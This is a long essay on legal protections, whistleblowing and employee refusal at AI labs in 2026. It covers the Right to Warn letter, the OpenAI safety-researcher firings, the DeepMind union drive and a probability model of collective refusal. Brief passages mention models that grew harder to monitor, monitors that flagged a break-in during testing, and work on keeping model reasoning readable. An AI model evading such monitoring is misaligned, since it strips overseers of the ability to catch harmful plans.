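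This preference is harder to defend when the regulator can't act. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when people are in imminent danger. European law can protect it in such an emergency or when the authorities have failed to respond. British law can also protect it, but the worker generally has to show that going public was reasonable and that she didn't do it for personal gain.

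Illinois may protect more kinds of reports starting in January 2027. Its new AI safety law, SB 315, bans retaliation for good-faith disclosure of a violation of the law and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR thinks this may protect disclosures to the press. The law wouldn't obviously help someone whose concern involved no violation.

METR notes that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations to staff who want advice before they report, and a legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers can help pay for further advice.

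### When a lab's shares are listed

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its staff when they report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can pay them a share of large penalties. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer no rewards, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

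Under these laws, whether staff can report some safety concerns depends on what the company told its investors. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it never releases a model without certain safeguards, and an evaluator learned that managers had secretly waived the rule. If the false statement mattered to investors, she could report it to the SEC. But if the company had warned investors that its models might be dangerous, she might have no fraud to report, because the warning would be true.

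Anthropic's audit firm now also has duties under Section 10A, which could apply to a breach of SB 53. But the firm has to report the breach to the board only if it is material to the accounts, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to be material for a company of Anthropic's size.

### Protection without a duty

None of these whistleblower laws requires individual employees to report a danger. SB 53 requires labs to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities", but its whistleblower section gives them only rights. An evaluator who said nothing about Monday's result would face no penalty under that section, whereas an engineer in British Columbia can face discipline for failing to report a significant risk.

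SB 53 places its reporting duties on the company, and most of them apply after something has gone wrong. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. LawAI notes that the company doesn't have to alert the state's emergency office to a catastrophic danger that hasn't yet caused an incident. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, but on Thursday that would be too late for the evaluator.

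Illinois has created something closer to a personal duty, but for auditors rather than lab staff. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The lead auditor must sign a report on whether the company followed the required procedures, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe.

Some of these laws let employees refuse work. California's general whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). If the evaluator's manager told her to skip a test that a large developer's framework required, this law would give her an enforceable right to refuse, regardless of the company's own policy.

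New York's law also protects employees who refuse to take part in legal activities that they reasonably believe are dangerous. A New York evaluator could therefore refuse to help prepare the release even if the lab had followed every rule. Britain protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect other people from serious and imminent danger, but a tribunal might not accept that a software release posed such a danger.

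The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has much less legal force. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026), President Trump published it on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is only "morally binding", though federal legislation could follow.

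An employee who discovers that her company skipped a promised audit has evidence of a broken promise, but not necessarily of an illegal act. In California, she would have much stronger protection if the company were a large developer and had put that promise in its safety framework.

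## What happened when individual lab staff objected, warned or resigned?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, more than a year before California's SB 53. He no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models became more capable. As he left, he had to decide whether to promise never to criticise it.

### The contract Kokotajlo wouldn't sign

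OpenAI's paperwork for departing staff contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned as part of their pay. For some people these shares were worth millions of dollars.

He and another former employee later alleged that an early deployment of GPT-4 in India had violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures. The model had been on sale for more than a year by then, so the allegation could embarrass the company but came too late to affect the release.

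The terms of OpenAI's contract became public in May 2024, and anger on social media led the company to release all its former employees from them, according to Newsday. That summer its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to CapEdge. About a week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan still made these terms a key issue in a letter to the company.

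OpenAI couldn't ask a colleague to sign the promise for Kokotajlo, an advantage that the evaluator with Monday's test result lacks. His refusal to sign probably helped draw public attention to an obscure clause, but the company changed course only after many other people had objected.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former lab staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four of them were OpenAI employees who stayed anonymous. In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they asked AI companies to commit to the following:

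- Don't use non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risks, or take away people's equity for it.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

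The signatories based their case on the public's interest in knowing about the risks and didn't invoke a professional code. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited OpenAI for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported. OpenAI has since published its Raising Concerns Policy, which still treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

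### An executive who opposed a product

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), in which the campaign group Demand Progress summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

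OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. No public evidence settles the matter. OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint against her, or it may have used one to remove a critic.

Adult mode was still due for release when the news broke in February, so her objection had not stopped it. She was much more senior than the evaluator, and she had raised the problem before the release. She seems to have relied on her own expertise and position, and the published accounts mention no professional code.

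Her dismissal became public in the same week as several resignations. An OpenAI researcher quit over the company's plans to put ads in ChatGPT, fearing that the ads could manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported.

### Coxon's warning reaches Congress

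Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. He had worked as a researcher for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. In posts on X on 8 September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent systems that improve themselves. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

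Coxon was describing what he had learned inside the industry about how the companies compete and what their staff believe. He didn't point to a failed test or a broken rule in the posts that the press quoted, and he didn't cite a professional code. He gave up his equity in Anthropic. Several current employees publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

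Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Other members suggested a special committee.

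But House leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more workdays scheduled before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damaged a person's credibility.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic was already planning to do. Coxon's posts may not have prompted this promise, since the Hugging Face break-in had been causing alarm since July. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the promise as a response to safety concerns in general.

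Politicians could easily repeat Coxon's warning because it was so broad. Its breadth also made it hard for a lab to act on without changing its whole business. By contrast, an evaluator who reports that a model can break into hardened software gives managers a specific release to reconsider.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

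This account comes from an October letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, led by Casar, which cited *The New York Times*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the warnings.

If the account is accurate, the executives made much the same choice as Thiokol's managers before the Challenger launch. The warning had already reached senior people, so a better reporting channel might not have changed their decision.

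OpenAI later built new monitors and tested them on a replay of the incident, where they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' view that better monitoring was worth some delay, though an attack is easier to detect when the monitor's designers already know what it looked like.

David Robinson, who also resigned from OpenAI in 2026, argued that its safety culture lacks redundancy, the engineering term for having a backup in case the first safeguard fails. The joints in Challenger's boosters had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both. A second safety team at a lab could also fail along with the first if both answered to the same executives and worked to the same launch date. A backup from someone who didn't share that deadline, such as an outside evaluator or a regulator, would be more useful.

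### Liguori and the lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, objected to how customers might use her employer's technology. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient. While on maternity leave, she learned more about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government.

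Liguori learned about the Nimbus contract largely from the news, so she had no secret to reveal. After returning to work in August 2025, she wrote to her colleagues and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google has said that its work with Israel isn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

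In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who had signed a petition against the deal, stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She appealed to conscience and to DeepMind's stated aim of benefiting humanity, but Google kept the contracts.

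She then criticised the company in public, although her employment contract had a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but the prospect of Google suing her was "different". British law already voids such clauses where they would block a protected disclosure, but criticising a lawful military contract may not count as one.

Another DeepMind researcher resigned over military work that October. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that the two departures prompted colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts. Dozens discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One employee told *The Washington Post* that the public often learned about potential harms only through disclosures by staff, according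 to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026).

In early November Google said that new employees would no longer face such restrictions after leaving. Existing contracts didn't change, but an executive told UK staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. This is an improvement, but staff would be safer if Google deleted the clause from every contract, because a later executive might interpret the promise differently.

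Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the change. Her resignation evidently helped draw attention to the clause, but so did the other researcher's departure, the internal protest and the press coverage. Google's reasons aren't public. Staff from Google DeepMind had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, and Google kept its lifetime clause for more than two years afterward.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

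OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October.

All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access for their own inquiry, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. He had also studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable enough for people to spot harmful plans. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

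OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the company later said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or the break-in. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

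The researchers described what the company had told them individually:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody specified what he had said wrong. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied.
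- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups. They denied leaking information about Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site that had reported concerns about how the model worked. They said they had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and that nobody had asked them about it.

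The two sides disagree most sharply about whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues reply that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets and still leave its staff unsure what they may tell an evaluator it has invited in.

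According to later reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. People who are leaking secrets might use that setting, but so might people who are careful about security, and Redwood was one of the groups OpenAI had invited to investigate. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything.

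OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its main official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He says the company also told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the board a memo about weak security.

### Were they whistleblowers?

Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more cautious, because he didn't know what the three fired employees had shared or with whom. He pointed out that sharing information with a private safety group generally has no legal protection, and thought it probably shouldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He added that this didn't make the firings right.

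The word may not fit anyway. By their own account, the researchers were doing assigned work with outside organisations, not exposing their employer, and in Balesni's case executives and board members knew about it.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) see hypocrisy in OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, signed the White House accord two weeks later, and then fired the researchers within days. This sequence is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't show why it fired them. A company could sincerely want to give evaluators access and still fire someone for sharing the wrong document with them. But if it wants staff to cooperate with evaluators, it needs to write down what staff may share.

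The three researchers appealed to OpenAI's mission, its public commitments and "the working norms of the time". They did not cite a professional code, and ACM's confidentiality rule would have been little help to them.

The accountants' rule on answering a successor auditor's questions would be a more useful model. If Korbak had had a similar duty to answer METR's questions, OpenAI would at least have had to argue about whether he went beyond it. Instead, he could rely only on his own understanding of what his job allowed.

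OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations to embed outside auditors, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI had already publicly promised to embed outside auditors, so agreeing required little more of it.

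The researchers said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it.

Much remained unknown at the end of October:

- what information OpenAI believes each person mishandled, and who received it
- which written policy applied at the time, and whether anyone had approved the contacts
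- whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs
- whether the researchers' views on safety played any part in the decision.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI about several of these points and requested answers by 13 November. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. The investigation's written findings and the policies in force that summer would probably settle more than further statements from either side. The best evidence about OpenAI's motive would be whether it treated similar breaches consistently.

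### Which decisions changed?

None of these people is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The researchers' letter doesn't describe an attempt to block Astra. By late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the House Democrats wanted that to continue. But no available evidence connects the pause to the dismissals.

The table covers only disputes that became public, so, like the studies of famous whistleblowers, it leaves out employees whose managers listened. For example, someone at OpenAI produced the test results that led the company to delay Astra in August, but that person never became famous.

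Labs changed their employment terms most readily. A company gives up some control over its reputation when it drops a non-disparagement clause, but it can lose revenue and its lead over competitors if it delays a model. Staff could also point to the exact sentence in the contract that was wrong.

| Case | Employment terms | Public policy | Company disclosure | Deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
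| Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter, 2024 | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms after a public outcry | No change clearly due to the case | OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy; cause not established | None known |
| OpenAI executive, January 2026 | None known | None known | None known | Adult mode still planned in February |
| Two OpenAI staff who warned about monitoring, 2026 | None known | Questions from House Democrats | OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to Congress | Executives kept to the schedule |
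| Coxon, September 2026 | None known | Several proposals, but no new law | OpenAI promised evaluators more access; cause not established | None known |
| Liguori, October 2026 | Google exempted new hires and promised not to enforce the clause against UK leavers; she was one of several influences | None known | None known | Google kept its military contracts |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | No new protection known | Questions from House Democrats | OpenAI repeated its promise on outside evaluators but gave few details of the firings | None known; cause of the October pause not established |

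## Does refusal work when someone else can do the task?

If the evaluator refuses to write a reassuring summary of Monday's test result, a colleague could write it instead. The evaluator would then have risked her job without delaying the release. If she expects this, she may decide not to refuse, and her colleagues may reason the same way.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, suggest that this fear helps explain why published guidelines have done so little to change how companies build AI. Developers had often asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs by objecting to work they thought unethical. The paper proposes making AI development a licensed profession like medicine, with one compulsory code.

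### How a shared code could make refusal safe

A social dilemma, as the paper defines it, is a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but doing so costs each person so much that they don't. The argument for a code then runs as follows:

1. Society wants developers to refuse to build harmful systems. Their employer wants to make money and survive in its market.
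2. A developer who refuses may lose her job, because the employer can find someone else to do the work.
3. Developers care about ethical AI, but they care more about staying employed, so most of them do the work.
4. Suppose every developer of medium- or high-risk AI needed a licence and could lose it for breaking the code. Anyone the employer hired as a replacement would then have the same reason to refuse.
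5. Employers would know this and would gain little by replacing the first developer, so she could refuse safely.

Strümke and colleagues extend the argument to companies. A company that turns down profitable but unethical work may lose out to a competitor, but the competitor can't do the work either if no developer will take it on.

The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on developers lacking a conscience. By the same argument, a company can't solve the problem by hiring ethicists, because they would be employees too, with the same reasons to keep quiet.

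The fourth step is the weakest. Strümke and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that another member of the profession would do what the code forbids, but they give no figures on how often professionals refuse. The Canadian crane company found a second engineer to certify its parts, and some prisons have found doctors for executions. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that medicine's system isn't foolproof and that codes might have less effect than they hope.

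The fifth step doesn't quite follow from the fourth, either. A manager might fire the evaluator even if her replacement would also refuse, because firing her would warn everyone else, so she would need legal protection as well as like-minded colleagues.

### What happens without a licence

An evaluator's replacement has no licence to lose, so she would refuse only out of conviction or concern for what colleagues might think. A 2026 dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon gives some indication of how reliable those motives are.

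Google's April deal with the Pentagon extends to classified military networks. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar contracts, and only Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

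Anthropic lost business by refusing, and the Pentagon still had several other suppliers, much as one would expect from the first three steps of the argument. But the companies that signed may have thought the contracts acceptable. A shared code would have stopped them only if the profession had first agreed to forbid such work, and AI developers disagree about military contracts far more than doctors disagree about executions.

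Individual engineers have sometimes seemed better placed to refuse. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021), an essay on the harms of software, says tech workers have power because they are "a scarce and valuable asset". It praises those who fought technologies they found repellent, even at the risk of their jobs.

*It's about power* (2023), a survey and interview study by David Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb, reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers let software engineers name their own ethical concerns instead of asking about a fixed list of principles. The concerns ranged from ordinary bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them, partly because their personal circumstances were insecure and partly because their employers' incentives conflicted with doing so.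 Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need more collective power to act on ethical problems, not just help recognising them.

This kind of study can't measure how often objections succeed, since people may remember their frustrations better than the problems a manager quietly fixed. But it casts doubt on the idea that engineers mainly need a better ethics code, because many of them already knew what they objected to.

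### How many colleagues would have to refuse?

Suppose that any one of k people could do a task, and that each would refuse with probability p, whatever the others decide. The task stays undone only if all of them refuse, which has probability pᵏ, so each additional person who might accept makes it less likely that the task stays undone.

If each person who could do a task has a 90 percent chance of refusing it, a group of two will block it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), but a group of twenty will block it only 12 percent of the time.

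| Chance that each person refuses | One person can do the task | Two people can | Five people can | Twenty people can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

If 20 other people could do the task, each would need about a 97 percent chance of refusing for there to be an even chance that none of them does it. Even a lab that hires conscientious people will often have someone who is willing to do the task, or who honestly thinks the model is safe.

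Licensing raises p, because someone who does a forbidden task could lose her career. It also lowers k if the law reserves the task for licence holders and few people hold a licence.

Restricting who may sign a document can do much more to block it than making everyone slightly more willing to refuse. Suppose 20 people at a lab could sign the evaluator's summary, and each would independently refuse with a probability of 90 percent. All of them must refuse to block the summary, and the chance of that is 12 percent. If a credible penalty raised each person's probability of refusing to 95 percent, the chance of blocking the summary would rise to 36 percent. If only two of the 20 were allowed to sign, it would be 81 percent without the penalty and 90 percent with it.

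This is a problem for the proposal by Strümke and colleagues to license every developer of risky AI. The licence would raise p, the probability that each developer refuses, but there could be thousands of licence holders. If 1,000 people could do a task and each refused with a probability of 99 percent, they would all refuse only about once in 23,000 cases. Finding someone willing would take the employer time, but a general licence would still protect the public much less than a short list of people who may sign.

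A company can create a short list without any licence by naming two people who must approve a release. But it can also add a third name when they refuse, so the list stays short only if someone outside the company controls it.

### Colleagues don't decide independently

In the model, each person decides alone, which is unrealistic in an office. The evaluator's colleagues would see the same test results, hear about her refusal, and notice what happened to her afterwards.

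Shared evidence can make a unanimous refusal much more likely. Suppose that half of all dangerous results are clear, and 99 percent of staff would refuse to play them down, while the other half are ambiguous, and 81 percent would refuse. The average is still 90 percent, but a group of 20 would all refuse, and so block the task, about 42 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if the refusal rate were 90 percent for every result. Nearly all of the blocked tasks would involve clear results. This is a good argument for precise rules, because more results are clear when everybody reads the rule the same way.

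In the extreme case, everybody makes the same choice, so the number of substitutes doesn't matter. A group that refuses 90 percent of the time blocks the task 90 percent of the time, whether it has two members or 200. Something like this may have happened in Missouri, where none of nearly 300 anaesthesiologists volunteered for the state's executions. If they had decided independently, and each had a 99 percent chance of refusing, all of them would have refused only about 5 percent of the time.

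A refusal can also discourage colleagues from refusing. If a lab fires the first person who refuses, the second will find it harder to do the same. Managers also don't choose substitutes at random, and an experienced manager probably knows whom to ask first. If 19 people would each refuse with a probability of 99 percent and a twentieth with a probability of only 10 percent, the chance that all 20 refuse and block the task is about 8 percent.

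A refusal can delay a task even if it doesn't stop it. If each person has a 90 percent chance of refusing and the manager doesn't know whom to ask, she will have to approach ten people on average to find one who agrees. That delay could matter a great deal to a release planned for Thursday, especially if the person who agrees needs a week to understand the tests.

### Work that needs many people

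Refusal works much better when the employer has to find several willing people instead of one. One person can sign a summary, but training and running a large model takes a whole team.

Suppose 20 specialists can work on a project that needs at least 10 of them. If each independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing, the project will be short of staff about 76 percent of the time. If it needed only one of them, refusals would block it about once in 27,000 cases. A group can therefore stop a large project even if a substantial minority are willing to carry on.

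This is the main reason to think staff might achieve together what none of them could alone. The best-known attempt at an AI company was a 2018 protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse drone footage.

About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract in 2018, and several resigned, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Google didn't renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Although the staff had no licence or binding code, there were many of them, their protest drew publicity, and Google was worried about losing them.

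But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's actions more than the military's. Google also removed its promise from its website in February 2025. The following year, more than 600 employees signed an open letter against the classified Pentagon deal, but Google went ahead with it.

Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, layoffs and heavy spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. This is plausible, though Google may also have become more interested in military work, or may have hired more people who don't object to it. One DeepMind researcher said that employees' leverage was never very direct and always depended on making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. If so, each protest has to be large enough to do that, whereas auditors keep their leverage from year to year because companies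 still need their signatures.

### The letter that brought back OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's staff won faster in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within a week Altman was back and most of those directors were gone. The letter helped, though investors were also pressing for his return.

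OpenAI's staff were in an unusually strong position. The company couldn't have replaced nearly all of them at once, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked much less by refusing to stay than dissenters usually do. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares.

This dispute was about who should run the company, not about a deployment decision, but it shows how much power a lab's staff can have when they act together. That power could also make labs less cautious. The employees used it to overturn a decision by the board, the only body inside OpenAI that can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model. If a future board stopped a release that most of the staff wanted, the staff could threaten to leave again.

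A professional code might help with this problem because it sets out what members should use their collective power for. A doctor who joins a boycott of executions is following a published rule that the public can criticise, whereas OpenAI's staff were following their own judgment about Altman, and perhaps their own interests.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London want a contractual right to refuse work. Their campaign began after Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at the company voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition, which would let the union negotiate on behalf of staff. Only union members took part, so the vote doesn't show what most employees think.

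The members want Google to restore the old promise and stop letting the US and Israeli militaries use its AI. According to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), they also demand an independent ethics body and a "right of moral refusal" for employees who object to particular projects.

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. The talks failed. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

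As of early December, the staff had not yet voted. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that they would vote soon and that the union would represent 1,200 employees. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 and describes their roles as product-focused, so the group may not include everyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities.

Winning the ballot would not by itself give anyone a right to refuse. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications since 30 October 2026, a union needs a majority of those voting to win recognition. That recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. Under the *Employment Relations Act 1999*, the two sides can agree to negotiate other matters, so Google could choose to discuss a right of refusal. Steinhorn says the company argues that the law limits employees to bargaining over subjects such as hours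 and holiday pay, not which contracts or technologies they work on.

Google seems to be right about what the law requires. A recognised union would still have more members and regular meetings with management, and it could offer to accept less on pay in exchange for a clause on refusal. But if the application fails after the tribunal has accepted it, the union can't apply again for the same group of workers for three years.

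A contractual right to refuse would make refusal less risky and so raise p. It wouldn't lower k, because Google could move the objector to another project and give the work to someone else. The demand for an ethics body may therefore matter more than the right to refuse, at least if the body could stop a project. The right would still be valuable to people who don't want to build something they consider wrong, even if it gets built anyway.

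Refusal could also become more powerful if many people refused together. The CWU's plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before she resigned, told Steinhorn that labs "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance. She added that a strike wasn't close.

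### Scarce researchers and capable models

The union's supporters are probably right that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. They say the company worries so much about people leaving that it hasn't had layoffs in years. AI also changes so fast that a new employee might need to learn a different model by the end of her training. Google's recent concessions on its lifetime non-disparagement clause are consistent with the supporters' view, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking at changing existing contracts too.

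Rare skills help an evaluator who refuses a task only if the task requires them. She may be one of the few people who can design a new training method, but if she refuses to write a summary, dozens of her colleagues can write it instead. The lab might work hard to keep her and still ignore her objection.

The employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to unionise now, before companies can claim that AI makes researchers replaceable. Anthropic's figures suggest they have reason to hurry. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

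AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported. DeepMind and Anthropic measured different things, so their figures don't show that Anthropic depends less on its staff. An engineer who directs a model as it writes code hasn't been replaced and can still refuse to direct it.

Even partial automation reduces the number of engineers a lab needs, which could weaken collective refusal long before AI can do the whole job. In the earlier example, a project that needed ten of 20 specialists stalled 76 percent of the time. If AI did enough of the work that the project needed only two, the same rate of refusal would stop it about once in 1,900 cases. Each remaining employee might be very important, but the lab would need only a few of them to be willing to do the work.

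### Can the model refuse?

If AI does the evaluator's work, it matters whether the AI can object. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector and decline a task it finds seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

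Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares some of these refusals to those of human staff. It points out that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic wants Claude to be one of the "many hands" that refuse.

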